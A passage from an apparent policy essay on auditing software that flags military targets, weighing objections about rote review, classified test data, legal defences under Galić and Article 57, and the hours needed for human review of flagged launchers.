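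If that happens, the software will become easier to audit, but the audit will show less about whether attacks were lawful. A unit could show that 95% of the people it attacked matched a profile, even though the legal test is whether they were taking part in hostilities. The specimen therefore does not turn clauses 1 and 6 into scores. The ICRC goes further and would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly.

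### What critics would say

Military lawyers would probably object first that people learn to fill in forms by rote. By the 150th flag, an analyst may be pasting the same sentence into every entry. An auditor can search for repeated sentences, but clause 9 helps more, since pasted text doesn't help anyone reject a false flag. Reviewers may try harder when they know they are being tested, so a supervisor would have to mix the test cases into ordinary rehearsals. People who satisfy the ten clauses may also stop thinking about whatever the clauses leave out, such as a launcher parked beside a clinic. Clause 6 is open-ended partly for this reason, but it can't ensure that reviewers think beyond the form.

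Secrecy is a stronger objection. An enemy who read the approved list, or learned the angles at which the software fails, would know how to hide. The clauses could be public while the lists and test results stayed classified, open only to inspectors with clearance. Outsiders would then have to trust the inspectors. A government could reduce the need for trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of each classified file on the day it took effect. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it would change if the file did. A court could use it years later to confirm that nobody had rewritten the file. Publishing the code would not reveal the file's contents to the enemy.

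A commander who followed every clause and killed a family would cite the file in their defense. Under the reasoning in Galić, the file would make it very hard to prove that no reasonable person could have believed the target was lawful. The requirement could state that compliance does not discharge the duties in Article 57, much as the Joint Chiefs state that their estimation method does not reduce anyone's legal obligations, but the file would still carry weight as evidence. Often it should, since a commander who followed every clause has usually been careful. The file also exposes the people who chose the numbers, because it would record who set the required share at 55% or who approved the software for the ministry on the basis of 40 trials.

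The last objection is that review takes time. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the 194 flags in the first area takes about 32 hours, or one shift for four analysts. The reviewer with separate data prevents 89 wrong attacks there and lets about five launchers go. In the area with 1,000 launchers, the same review takes 173 hours, prevents 81 wrong attacks and lets about 48 launchers go. On Wolf's reading of "feasible", the case for reviewing every flag is much stronger in the first area than in the second, and a staff could make that calculation before the operation.

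Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker whose own choice of method shortens the time for checking cannot use lack of time as an excuse. This is persuasive for planned strikes on buildings, but an attacker does not choose the time available when a mobile launcher may fire at a city and drive away within minutes. Clause 7 allows the commander to attack without the separate source, at a known risk of error, since only about half of the software's flags in the example are right. If a unit had used this waiver for 150 of its 194 flags, an inspector could check the saved images to see how many of those vehicles were in a firing position.
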